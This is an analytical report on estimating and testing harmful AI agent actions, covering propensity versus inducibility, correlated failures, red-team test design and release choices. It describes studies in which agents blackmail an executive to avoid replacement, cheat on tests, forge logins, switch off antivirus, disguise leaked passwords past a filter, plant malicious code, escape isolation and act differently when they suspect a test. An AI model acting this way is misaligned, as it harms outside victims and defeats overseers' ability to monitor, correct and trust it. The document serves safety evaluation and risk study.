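The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the person making it has the information first. If the company can't block smears and thinks the two mixes are equally likely, it would choose retraining, which leaves an average of 27 smears a month. If it learned the mix first, it would use user checks in one case, leaving 15, and retraining in the other, leaving 13. The average would then be 14, so knowing the mix would prevent an average of 13 smears a month.

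If the company could block smears at equal cost, knowing the mix would save nothing, because the company would choose blocking either way. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) states the general rule that information has no value unless it can change a decision, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

Knowing the mix also does little to help the potential targets Shambaugh had in mind, because they can't retrain a stranger's model or check its users. The company that hosts the agent is in a different position.

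The 13 smears are the most an investigation could prevent, because that figure assumes the investigation always identifies the mix correctly. An investigation that was right 80% of the time would prevent between 6 and 7. If it were right less than about 59% of the time, it would prevent none, because retraining would be the company's best choice whatever the investigators reported. Solving a single case wouldn't be enough either, because even certainty about who was behind MJ Rathbun's attack would be weak evidence about who was behind the next sixty.

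Sometimes a company has no good basis for estimating the probability of each mix. Brown and Cox recommend considering the whole range of plausible probabilities and choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Without blocking, that option would be retraining, which leaves at most 41 smears, compared with 51 for user checks.

### An inference that runs one way

Shambaugh treated an unprompted case as evidence about instructed ones, arguing that an agent drifting into an attack shows "how easy it would be for someone to elicit that behavior".

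The inference is reasonable, within limits. Someone who knows what set-up produced an unprompted attack can copy it and keep running the agent until it happens again. If the chance of an attack on each run is p, this takes 1/p runs on average. An action with a 1% chance per run would take about a hundred runs, which could be scripted. A one-in-a-million action would take about a million runs, which may be possible but wouldn't be easy. MJ Rathbun's attack doesn't show which of these probabilities is closer to the real one, because nobody knows how many similar agents ran without attacking anyone.

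Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write something like the attack if someone asked through their websites. But a person could disguise the request. The commenter "ag" thought that anyone behind MJ Rathbun would have asked for "an emotional response arguing against discrimination".

The reverse inference, from high inducibility to high propensity, doesn't hold. Inducibility is how little effort, skill and money it takes to get an agent to perform a harmful action, and propensity is how often the agent performs it when nobody is trying to make it. For example, an agent might write a smear for anyone who asks but never write one unasked.

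Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't get the sentence. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Using that figure for agents working alone would overestimate their cheating about thirteenfold.

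*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found a similar gap for milder tendencies, such as introversion and risk-taking. Models differed substantially in their default behavior, but most of them closely followed prompts that pushed them toward or away from a tendency. Two models that follow such prompts equally well can therefore behave quite differently without them.

Inducibility still has some bearing on unprompted harm, because harmful actions can be induced by ordinary circumstances. An operator could easily write Vaid's extra sentence without meaning to encourage cheating. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that instructions to pursue goals or act independently affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in models at every level of capability. The more capable models were also more sensitive to conflicts between goals. So p depends on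 the set-up as well as the model, and if a single sentence can cause an action, somebody will probably write it by accident eventually. This is a good reason to measure propensity separately.

### Willing people and ordinary runs

Instructed harm grows with the number of people willing to order it and how often each tries, while unprompted harm grows with the number of runs. If the company takes on five times as much ordinary work without attracting more malicious users, only the unprompted smears increase.

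In the worked example, this would turn 50 instructed and 10 unprompted smears into 50 of each. User checks would then leave 55 smears and retraining would leave 45, so retraining would become the better of the two. Growth alone would reverse the choice, with no change in the users or the model. Blocking would leave 20, so it would still be the best option if the company had it.

Shambaugh's point about one person running a hundred agents complicates this. If agents are cheap, each malicious person can make many more attempts, so instructed harm can grow quickly even if the number of such people stays the same. But instructed harm still requires at least one malicious person, while unprompted harm can occur without one if there are enough runs.

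With enough runs, even a very rare action becomes almost certain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the chance that an action happens at least once in n queries by multiplying together the chances that each query does not produce it:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If every run has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a smear, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A million runs would produce about ten smears.

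Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also forecast such failures from smaller tests by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour and extrapolating from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and the misuse forecasts assume that people don't adapt. Assuming such stability seems fair for a company whose ordinary work changes little, but less so for people who learn from each refusal.

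### People choose targets and adapt

Threat shifting, in which adversaries change their plans when they meet a safeguard, is a problem for the formula itself. Brown and Cox criticised a very similar formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. They objected that terrorists do their own research before choosing where to strike.

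In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Success would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so by the formula, the defender should protect heavily against B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Protecting heavily against B would save 540,000 lives on average, and protecting lightly against both would save 576,000. The best defence has changed because the attacker will know whether B works, even though the defender has learned nothing new.

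The company's malicious users can adapt too. Someone who loses an account can open another under a false name or switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run, so the company shouldn't expect user checks to keep stopping 90% of instructed smears. In the mix with 50 instructed smears, user checks would still beat retraining until their success rate fell below 38%.

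The factors in the formula can also depend on one another. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) questions whether such formulas can guide spending on defences. Brown and Cox give the example of a patient attacker who waits until success is likely, and so attacks less often but succeeds more often. This dependence can also help the defender. If user checks deter some people, they reduce N as well as f, and an estimate based only on the share of smears stopped would undervalue the checks. Brown and Cox note that deterrence matters for security but plays no role in risk assessment for safety systems.

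Past rates usually predict an ordinary model's actions better than a human attacker's, because the model doesn't read about the company's new defence and wait for a better moment. Some agents do work around obstacles, as in July's hacking tests.

### Copies of one model can fail together

The formula gives an average, and very different patterns of failure can have the same average. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of submitting a dangerous patch in a given month. The average is ten patches a month. If the agents fail independently, most months will have between 4 and 16. If they all fail together, there will be no dangerous patches in 99 months out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. A software project might cope with ten dangerous patches a month, but a thousand at once could overwhelm its reviewers.

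Most real cases will be somewhere in between. If every pair of agents has the same correlation r, and n is the number of agents, the variance in the share that fail is:

p(1 − p) × [1/n + r(n − 1)/n]

The variance measures how far the share tends to stray from its average. If r is zero, the variance approaches zero as the company adds agents. Otherwise, it never falls below r × p(1 − p). With 1,000 agents and a 1% failure rate, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the typical deviation from about 3 patches a month to about 32.

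Buying models from several companies may not prevent correlated errors. In a study of AI agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), pairs of capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than pairs of weaker models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds outside finance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

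Different models can still behave very differently. When Vaid showed agents a teammate's accepted cheat, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while most agents running some other models copied the cheat. Vaid also found that failures can spread between agents. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

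People who want to do harm usually act at different times and for their own reasons, unless someone organises them. But if they use agents, their attacks can become correlated. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt could trigger every agent built on the same model. An outsider who finds such a prompt could set off hundreds of injected actions in an afternoon. An unusual task that reaches many agents at once could also trigger harmful actions across them without anyone planning it.

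Defences can also fail in clusters. A filter that stops 80% of smears might let through about one in five every month, or it might stop all of them for four months and none in the fifth. The formula gives both filters the same value, but the company may prefer one to the other.

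## Testing how easily the action can be brought about

A company choosing between defences against a harmful action needs to know how often its agent performs the action unasked (propensity) and how easily someone can get the agent to perform it (inducibility). Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, can measure either. But one test rarely measures both, because the harder testers try to induce the action, the less they learn about how often the agent performs it unasked.

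In many published tests, the testers never ask for the harm, but they build a situation in which doing harm is the easiest way to finish the job. The results are easier to interpret if the testers increase the human input in steps and keep everything else the same.

### From an ordinary task to retraining

Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent would publish an attack on a maintainer who rejects its code. It could test the agent in six steps:

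| Step | What the tester adds | What to record | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Nothing; the agent submits a fix and the maintainer rejects it | Rate, number of runs, whether the agent worked alone | Propensity |
| Pointed personality | Lines such as "Don't stand down" in the personality file | Rate with and without the lines, number of runs, how many customers write such lines | Propensity in that set-up |
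| Conflict of goals | An order to get the fix accepted, with no honest way left to do it | Rate, number of runs, how often the tester rewrote the scenario | Propensity under pressure, or inducibility if the tester kept rewriting |
| Text from a stranger | A comment urging the agent to expose the maintainer | Successes within a fixed number of attempts, cost, skill | Inducibility by outsiders |
| Explicit request | An instruction to write the attack, first plain and then disguised | Attempts, time, money and skill needed for a success | Inducibility by the operator or a user |
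| Retraining | Further training that weakens the model's refusals | Data, computing cost, expertise, whether the model still works well | Inducibility by anyone who can alter the model |

The tester should use the same tools and the same definition of an attack throughout, and change one thing at a time. If the company is comparing defences, it should switch them off during these tests.

Ordinary tasks need by far the most runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no attacks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the rate after a clean test:

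highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 1,000 runs without taking the harmful action, a rate of three in 1,000 is still plausible. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. Testing whether an explicit request produces the action takes far fewer. If the request works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing the action at least once.

False alarms also matter more when the action is rare. If one ordinary run in 10,000 contains an attack and a detector wrongly flags one run in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber attacks ten to one. Vaid used an automatic detector to find agents that cheated on programming problems, then had models check the flagged submissions without knowing the experimental condition. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flagged submissions were cheats, although a revised detector later reached at least 99%.

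### Ordinary tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a test large enough to pick up rare behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that agents had done for its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new one. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor then flagged severe misbehaviour, defined as actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to.

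The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. At these rates, a test of 100 runs of either model would most likely have produced no flags.

Astra may have improved slightly less than the flags suggest. The monitor relied on each model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some misbehaviour may have gone unflagged. OpenAI also warns that its engineers' tasks differ from its customers'.

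*Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes tests in which the security company Irregular gave agents routine office work on a simulated corporate network. The instructions never mentioned hacking. In one test, a lead agent sent an analyst agent to fetch a document from the company's wiki. When the wiki denied access, the lead agent refused to accept this as a reason for failing. The analyst then read the wiki's source code, found a secret key in it and forged an administrator's login. In another test, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malware. When Windows Defender blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password in a script and used it to switch Defender off.

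These cases show that agents doing office work can start hacking without being asked. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because Irregular says only that it occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs". Irregular also put pressure on its agents in ways that developers commonly do, such as telling them that a task is urgent and must be completed, and it lists this pressure among the likely causes of the hacking. A tester following the steps above would first run the same tasks without it.

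OpenAI does give rates for a milder version of the same situation, in which an agent doing office work meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that its other safeguards, which it had switched off, would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts.

### Personalities, goals and pressure

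For the personality step, a tester could run an agent with MJ Rathbun's file, run it again without the section about not standing down, and compare the results. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, varying the agent's goal. It told Claude Opus 4 to pursue one of eight goals while working for a fictional company that was moving in a different direction, then had a supposed rival ask for confidential blueprints. None of the goals called for a leak. The model leaked the blueprints in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first, and in 84% when its goal was to protect individual autonomy.

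The same study is better known for its blackmail experiment. Anthropic's researchers put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email and told them to serve American interests. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive with conflicting aims planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The five models Anthropic highlighted threatened to expose the affair in 79% to 96% of runs. The rates for all 16 ranged from zero to 96%.

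When the researchers then removed the conflict of goals but kept the planned replacement, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 86%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to about zero. When they removed both, no model blackmailed anyone. Those control runs are the closest in the study to an ordinary task, but with only 100 runs per model, true rates of up to about 3% are still plausible.

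All of these models are now old, and later ones have done better on some related tests and worse on others. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 when they worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000.

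Astra did much worse in a simulation of hacking exercises. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models a target to break into and, in most scenarios, a note that every attempt so far had failed. Internet access seemed to be on by accident. A model wrote the 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. Other models simulated all the tools, so no attack could reach a real system.

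Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive the project's maintainers or submitted harmless changes first. Some runs ended early because the model could not get past a simulated CAPTCHA, so the rates might have been higher with more time. This is a good reason to record both how far each run got and whether it succeeded.

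Nobody asked for these attacks, but we should not expect a 29% rate in ordinary work, because Souly and colleagues told the model that wrote the scenarios which kinds of situation were likely to produce the behaviour.

OpenAI also tested both models on very difficult hacking problems, where Sol behaved much worse than Astra. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that part in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. The two tests differed in many ways, and it is unclear which difference explains the reversal. Vaid reports a similar puzzle with cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A modeller shouldn't assume that the model that behaves better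 in one scenario will also behave better in another.

Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, telling it to use its best judgement and proceed, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. MJ Rathbun's operator gave similar replies by hand, so a tester should include a set-up with a distracted operator. If the agent attacks only after such a reply, the action is at least partly configured, and a real answer from a person might have prevented it.

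### Text from strangers and from other agents

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, examined what outsiders could get six OpenClaw agents to do. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. In the paper's eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands.

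In the first case, a researcher called Natalie asked Ash, someone else's agent, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more requests, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. Natalie confirmed, and Ash lost access to its email. The attack needed persistence but no technical skill, which a tester should record when assessing inducibility.

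Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates, because a single example is enough to prove a weakness exists. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, so their results apply best to operators who ignore it too. The agents rarely used the features that let them act unprompted, and kept asking their owners for instructions even after being told to work autonomously. The eleven cases are therefore a poor guide to what agents do on their own.

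To compare models, a tester must fix the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, ran 1,810 known prompt-injection attacks on OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. A figure like 27% could come from a 2% chance on every attempt, or from a few scenarios that nearly always succeed and many that never do. An attacker who can choose the scenario would much prefer the second case, so the report should show how the successes were spread across scenarios.

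The results also depend on which attacks are used. When OpenAI used its own automated attacker, the injection success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. That is an eighteenfold improvement, compared with threefold in Gray Swan's test. The two tests use different measures, but OpenAI had also used the same kind of attacker in training, and a model may resist familiar attacks better than new ones.

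Vaid tested the influence of another agent instead of a stranger. To find out why agents so readily copied a teammate's accepted cheat, Vaid changed one feature at a time. Showing a working cheat with no name attached to agents working alone raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Approval seems to explain much of the effect, but seeing a method that works also contributes.

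Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore show how easily cheating spreads once it has started, but not how often it would start in a real company.

An agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team, so the tester should try both. Agents that share a record can't count as independent runs, because one early cheat can influence all of them. A cheat on one problem can also influence how a single agent handles the next. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A tester who wants independent runs should start each one with a new agent and an empty record.

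### Explicit requests and retraining

At the explicit request step, the tester plays an operator or user who wants the harm. The tester starts with a plain request, moves on to disguised ones, and records how many attempts each success took. OpenAI uses a strict version of this measure for jailbreaks, in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts.

Irregular's third test belongs here, although Irregular groups it with the wiki and backup cases as hacking that nobody asked for. A malicious user asked two agents to draft a social media post that included system passwords. A filter blocked the post. One agent objected to the request, but the other argued that management had approved it, and together they disguised the password so that the filter missed it. The user had asked for the leak but hadn't told the agents to evade the filter. A threat model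 should record both facts, since complying with a malicious request and evading a filter may need different fixes.

Retraining requires access to the model's parameters, or to a service that adjusts them, so this step is especially relevant to open-weight models. Someone with that access can train the model on further examples so that it refuses less. The tester records how much the retraining cost, how much expertise it took and whether the model still does its ordinary work well. The tester can't infer anything from the result about the original model's propensity, because retraining in effect produces a different model.

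### What a contrived test can show

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals it is not supposed to have, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn language. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to their subjects, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

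The worry about the blackmail study is that a contrived prompt reveals what the tester was hoping to find. Anthropic itself provides much of the evidence for this. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. In the prompts, they implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable in time. They also acknowledged that placing the affair so close to the shutdown plan might have nudged the models into using it.

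This is a serious problem for claims about propensity. An agent's overall rate of misbehaviour depends on how often each situation comes up:

overall rate = sum over situations (share of runs × rate in that situation)

Suppose one run in 100,000 resembles the blackmail scenario and the rest resemble the control runs. At a blackmail rate of 96%, the first group would add about one case per 100,000 runs. The rest could add anywhere from none to about 3,000, because 100 control runs without blackmail can't rule out a rate of 3%. A tester who wants to know the propensity should therefore do more control runs, since measuring the 96% more precisely would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

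The objection is much weaker against claims about how easily the action can be brought about. A malicious operator would also rewrite a prompt until it worked, and the test is meant to measure what someone who wants the harmful action can get a model to do. The blackmail study shows that people with time and some skill could get most of these models to blackmail a fictional executive without telling them to.

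Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes still applies. One success proves that an action is possible, but to show that it is easy, the tester has to count the failed attempts and rewrites of the prompt. The tester also has to check that the same prompt would work outside the simulation, where the emails and the victim are real.

Contrived material can also understate a problem. Vaid found that agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

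Some evidence largely avoids the objection because it comes from tests that weren't designed to make models misbehave. AISI runs hacking exercises to measure what models can do. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some of these exercises, meaning it did something prohibited or out of scope to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of them. These rates apply only to hacking exercises. The attacks on real people and organisations that AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in July also began during a routine hacking exercise.

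### When the model suspects a test

A test that uses an ordinary task works only if the agent treats the task as ordinary. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. It concluded that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those runs. Anthropic warns that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But if suspecting a test did make the model less likely to blackmail, tests that models recognise will make them look safer than they are.

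Suspicion might also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking a simulated victim. Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of Astra's attacks, though they still find its behaviour concerning. OpenAI adds that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. An agent that attacks only what it believes to be fake may therefore still be unsafe.

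Either effect matters most for ordinary tasks, where rates of misbehavior are already low. If a model suspects a test in half its runs and never misbehaves in those, the measured rate is half the real one. If it becomes suspicious whenever a temptation appears, the measured rate could be zero.

AISI found that this second possibility is hard to remove. Its researchers built a simulated workplace where models could not reliably tell simulated ordinary tasks from real ones. When asked, however, the models could still recognise alignment tests from the tasks themselves. Replaying ordinary work avoids this problem but offers few temptations to misbehave, and adding temptations makes the test easier to recognise.

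Models can also suspect a test when given replayed work. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but unstated suspicion could still contribute. In Apollo's tests, Astra said it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

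A model's suspicion that it is being tested does less to undermine a test of how easily the action can be brought about. If an explicit request succeeds, the tester has shown that such a request can work, whatever the model believed. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have refused only because it noticed the test. If a model attacks more readily when it thinks nothing is real, an attacker can tell it that nothing is real, so testers should include that lie among their disguised requests.

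### Wording the results

A report on propensity should give the number of runs, the kind of task and how often the model voiced suspicion. A report on inducibility should say who tried to induce the action, what access they had, how many attempts they made and what the attempts cost. Both should say which safeguards were on. The title of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) includes the words "in simulations", but a reader who sees only the 29% figure could easily mistake it for a measure of the model's behaviour in real use.

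| Result | Wording to avoid | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blackmail test | Claude Opus 4 blackmails people 96% of the time | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of a scenario that testers had tuned to produce blackmail; it did so in none of the control runs |
| OpenAI's replayed tasks | Astra misbehaves in 0.063% of runs | A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 replayed internal coding tasks; Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% |
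| Gray Swan's injection test | Astra obeys strangers 8.5% of the time | With 15 attempts per scenario at known attacks and safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% |
| Shapira and colleagues' case studies | AI agents obey strangers | Researchers got some agents to obey people who did not own them; they did not measure how often this happens |

Claims about what an agent can do are worth separating from claims about what it does. If a tester asks for a smear and gets one, it is fair to report that "the agent can produce a smear", as long as the same sentence says how much effort that took. Reporting that "the agent produces smears" requires a rate from runs in which nobody was trying to get one. If 1,000 such runs produce no smears, "we saw no smears in 1,000 runs, so the rate is probably below three in 1,000" is more accurate than "the agent does not produce smears".

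OpenAI separates the two claims when discussing whether Astra can evade its monitors. It says that Astra sometimes does, though this finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to try, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol in other tests. A single safety score would have hidden that difference. If a tester has measured only one of the two, the report should list the other as "not measured" so that readers don't substitute the wrong number.

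## Deciding whether to release a model

Tests measure how a model behaves under particular conditions, and the release decision largely determines the conditions in which it will be used. Broadly, a developer can publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), host the model on its own computers and offer it to the public with safeguards, or limit it to selected users or its own staff.

| Origin | Open weights | Hosted access with safeguards | Selected users or internal use |
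|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Anyone can order the harm, including people who retrain the model to refuse less | The host can refuse, filter and ban, though some users will get round this | Few hostile outsiders; employees, invited users and thieves remain |
| Configured | Each operator chooses the set-up, and nobody can enforce limits on it | The host can limit permissions and correct a bad default for everyone | Fewer operators, often with wider permissions |
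| Injected | The developer can't make anyone install a fix | The host can filter known attacks | Possible wherever the agent reads outsiders' text |
| Unprompted | Possible on every copy, with no central monitoring | The host can monitor runs and retrain the model | Fewer runs, but often more access and fewer filters |

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights leaves all four origins of harmful actions in place and lets more people alter the model itself. It also removes the one party who could block any user's actions. If someone uses a hosted model to smear another person, the host can close their account, but it can't stop someone running a downloaded copy. A website can still take the smear down. Many people also use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can ban them, but anyone banned can run the model on their own hardware.

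*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five distinctive properties of open models: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run them locally, the inability to withdraw access, and poor monitoring. Customisability matters most for harm that a human instructs, because a hostile user can train away the model's refusals. An operator could also weaken them by accident while retraining the model for an ordinary job. Poor monitoring and the inability to withdraw access make harm harder to stop, whatever its origin.

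Suppose a developer learns after release that its model sometimes plants malicious code when a task is hard. A developer that hosts the model can retrain it and switch every customer to the new version. If the weights are open, the developer can only publish a corrected version, which people may not install. Careful operators probably will, since they don't want their agents attacking strangers, but people who want malicious code will keep the old version. Fixing an open-weight model after release can therefore do some good against harmful actions the agent takes unprompted, but almost none against those a person instructs it to take.

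### Hosted access with safeguards

With hosted access, harmful actions can still arise from all four origins, but the host has a chance to act on each. Anthropic's (2026) history of its safety policy describes four layers of protection planned in 2024: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a process for finding and patching jailbreaks. Anthropic designed these layers to prevent misuse, especially help with weapons. A filter on the model's output might also stop an unprompted action if it classifies the action as dangerous, but a filter trained to detect questions about nerve agents won't flag an AI agent switching off a security check.

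A host can also restrict some capabilities and leave the rest open to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Whether such a limit prevents unprompted hacking depends on how it works. If the model only refuses hacking requests from ordinary users, it may still start hacking on its own when a wiki denies it access.

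Public access also means many more ordinary runs, so even a model that rarely takes harmful actions unprompted can take a steady number of them. But the host has a good chance of noticing them unless the operator spreads the work over several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

### Selected users and internal use

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model comes without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Leaving them out is sensible as far as misuse goes, because a defender who asks how to exploit a flaw is usually doing their job. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would vet partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their work, and called this vetting a "compensating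 control" where a partner needed looser safeguards.

Vetting makes up for only part of what the filters did, however. A background check on the operator doesn't make an agent less likely to attack a stranger's software unprompted. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stops 80% of unprompted attacks, so 20% get through. If a developer cuts the number of runs by 90% but removes the filter, the attacks that get through fall only by half, from 20% of the original total to 10%. Keeping the filter as well would have cut them by 90%.

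Vetting users would not have prevented the July attacks by Mythos 5, because any vetting process would have approved AISI, which was running the model. AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and it has since warned that agents in internal or privileged settings can cause harm by exceeding their remit.

Before those attacks, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) had argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers were wrong to judge an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview, only by what a malicious user might do with it. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model but also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Verma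 and Tkeshelashvili objected that the comparison makes the risk look voluntary. The objection has some force, since the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July had not agreed to take any risk. But Anthropic is right that greater skill can lead to greater exposure to danger, and the same applies to any model that gets more access because it behaves better.

Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored internal use. For unprompted actions, the decision to begin internal use may therefore matter more than the decision to launch publicly.

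A developer can go further and keep a model to itself. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Internal use removes hostile customers, but it can still harm people outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although OpenAI had not told them to target it.

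*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff disagree about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some people inside and outside the companies question whether to train new ones at all.

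Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covers training and its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even against its own interests. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would address the worry about releasing too soon, but not what happens inside the company in the meantime. The sources are anonymous and the report gives no rates of misbehaviour, so we can't tell from it how likely an internal accident is. But if the models really are that hard to contain, keeping them internal does little to address these employees' concern.

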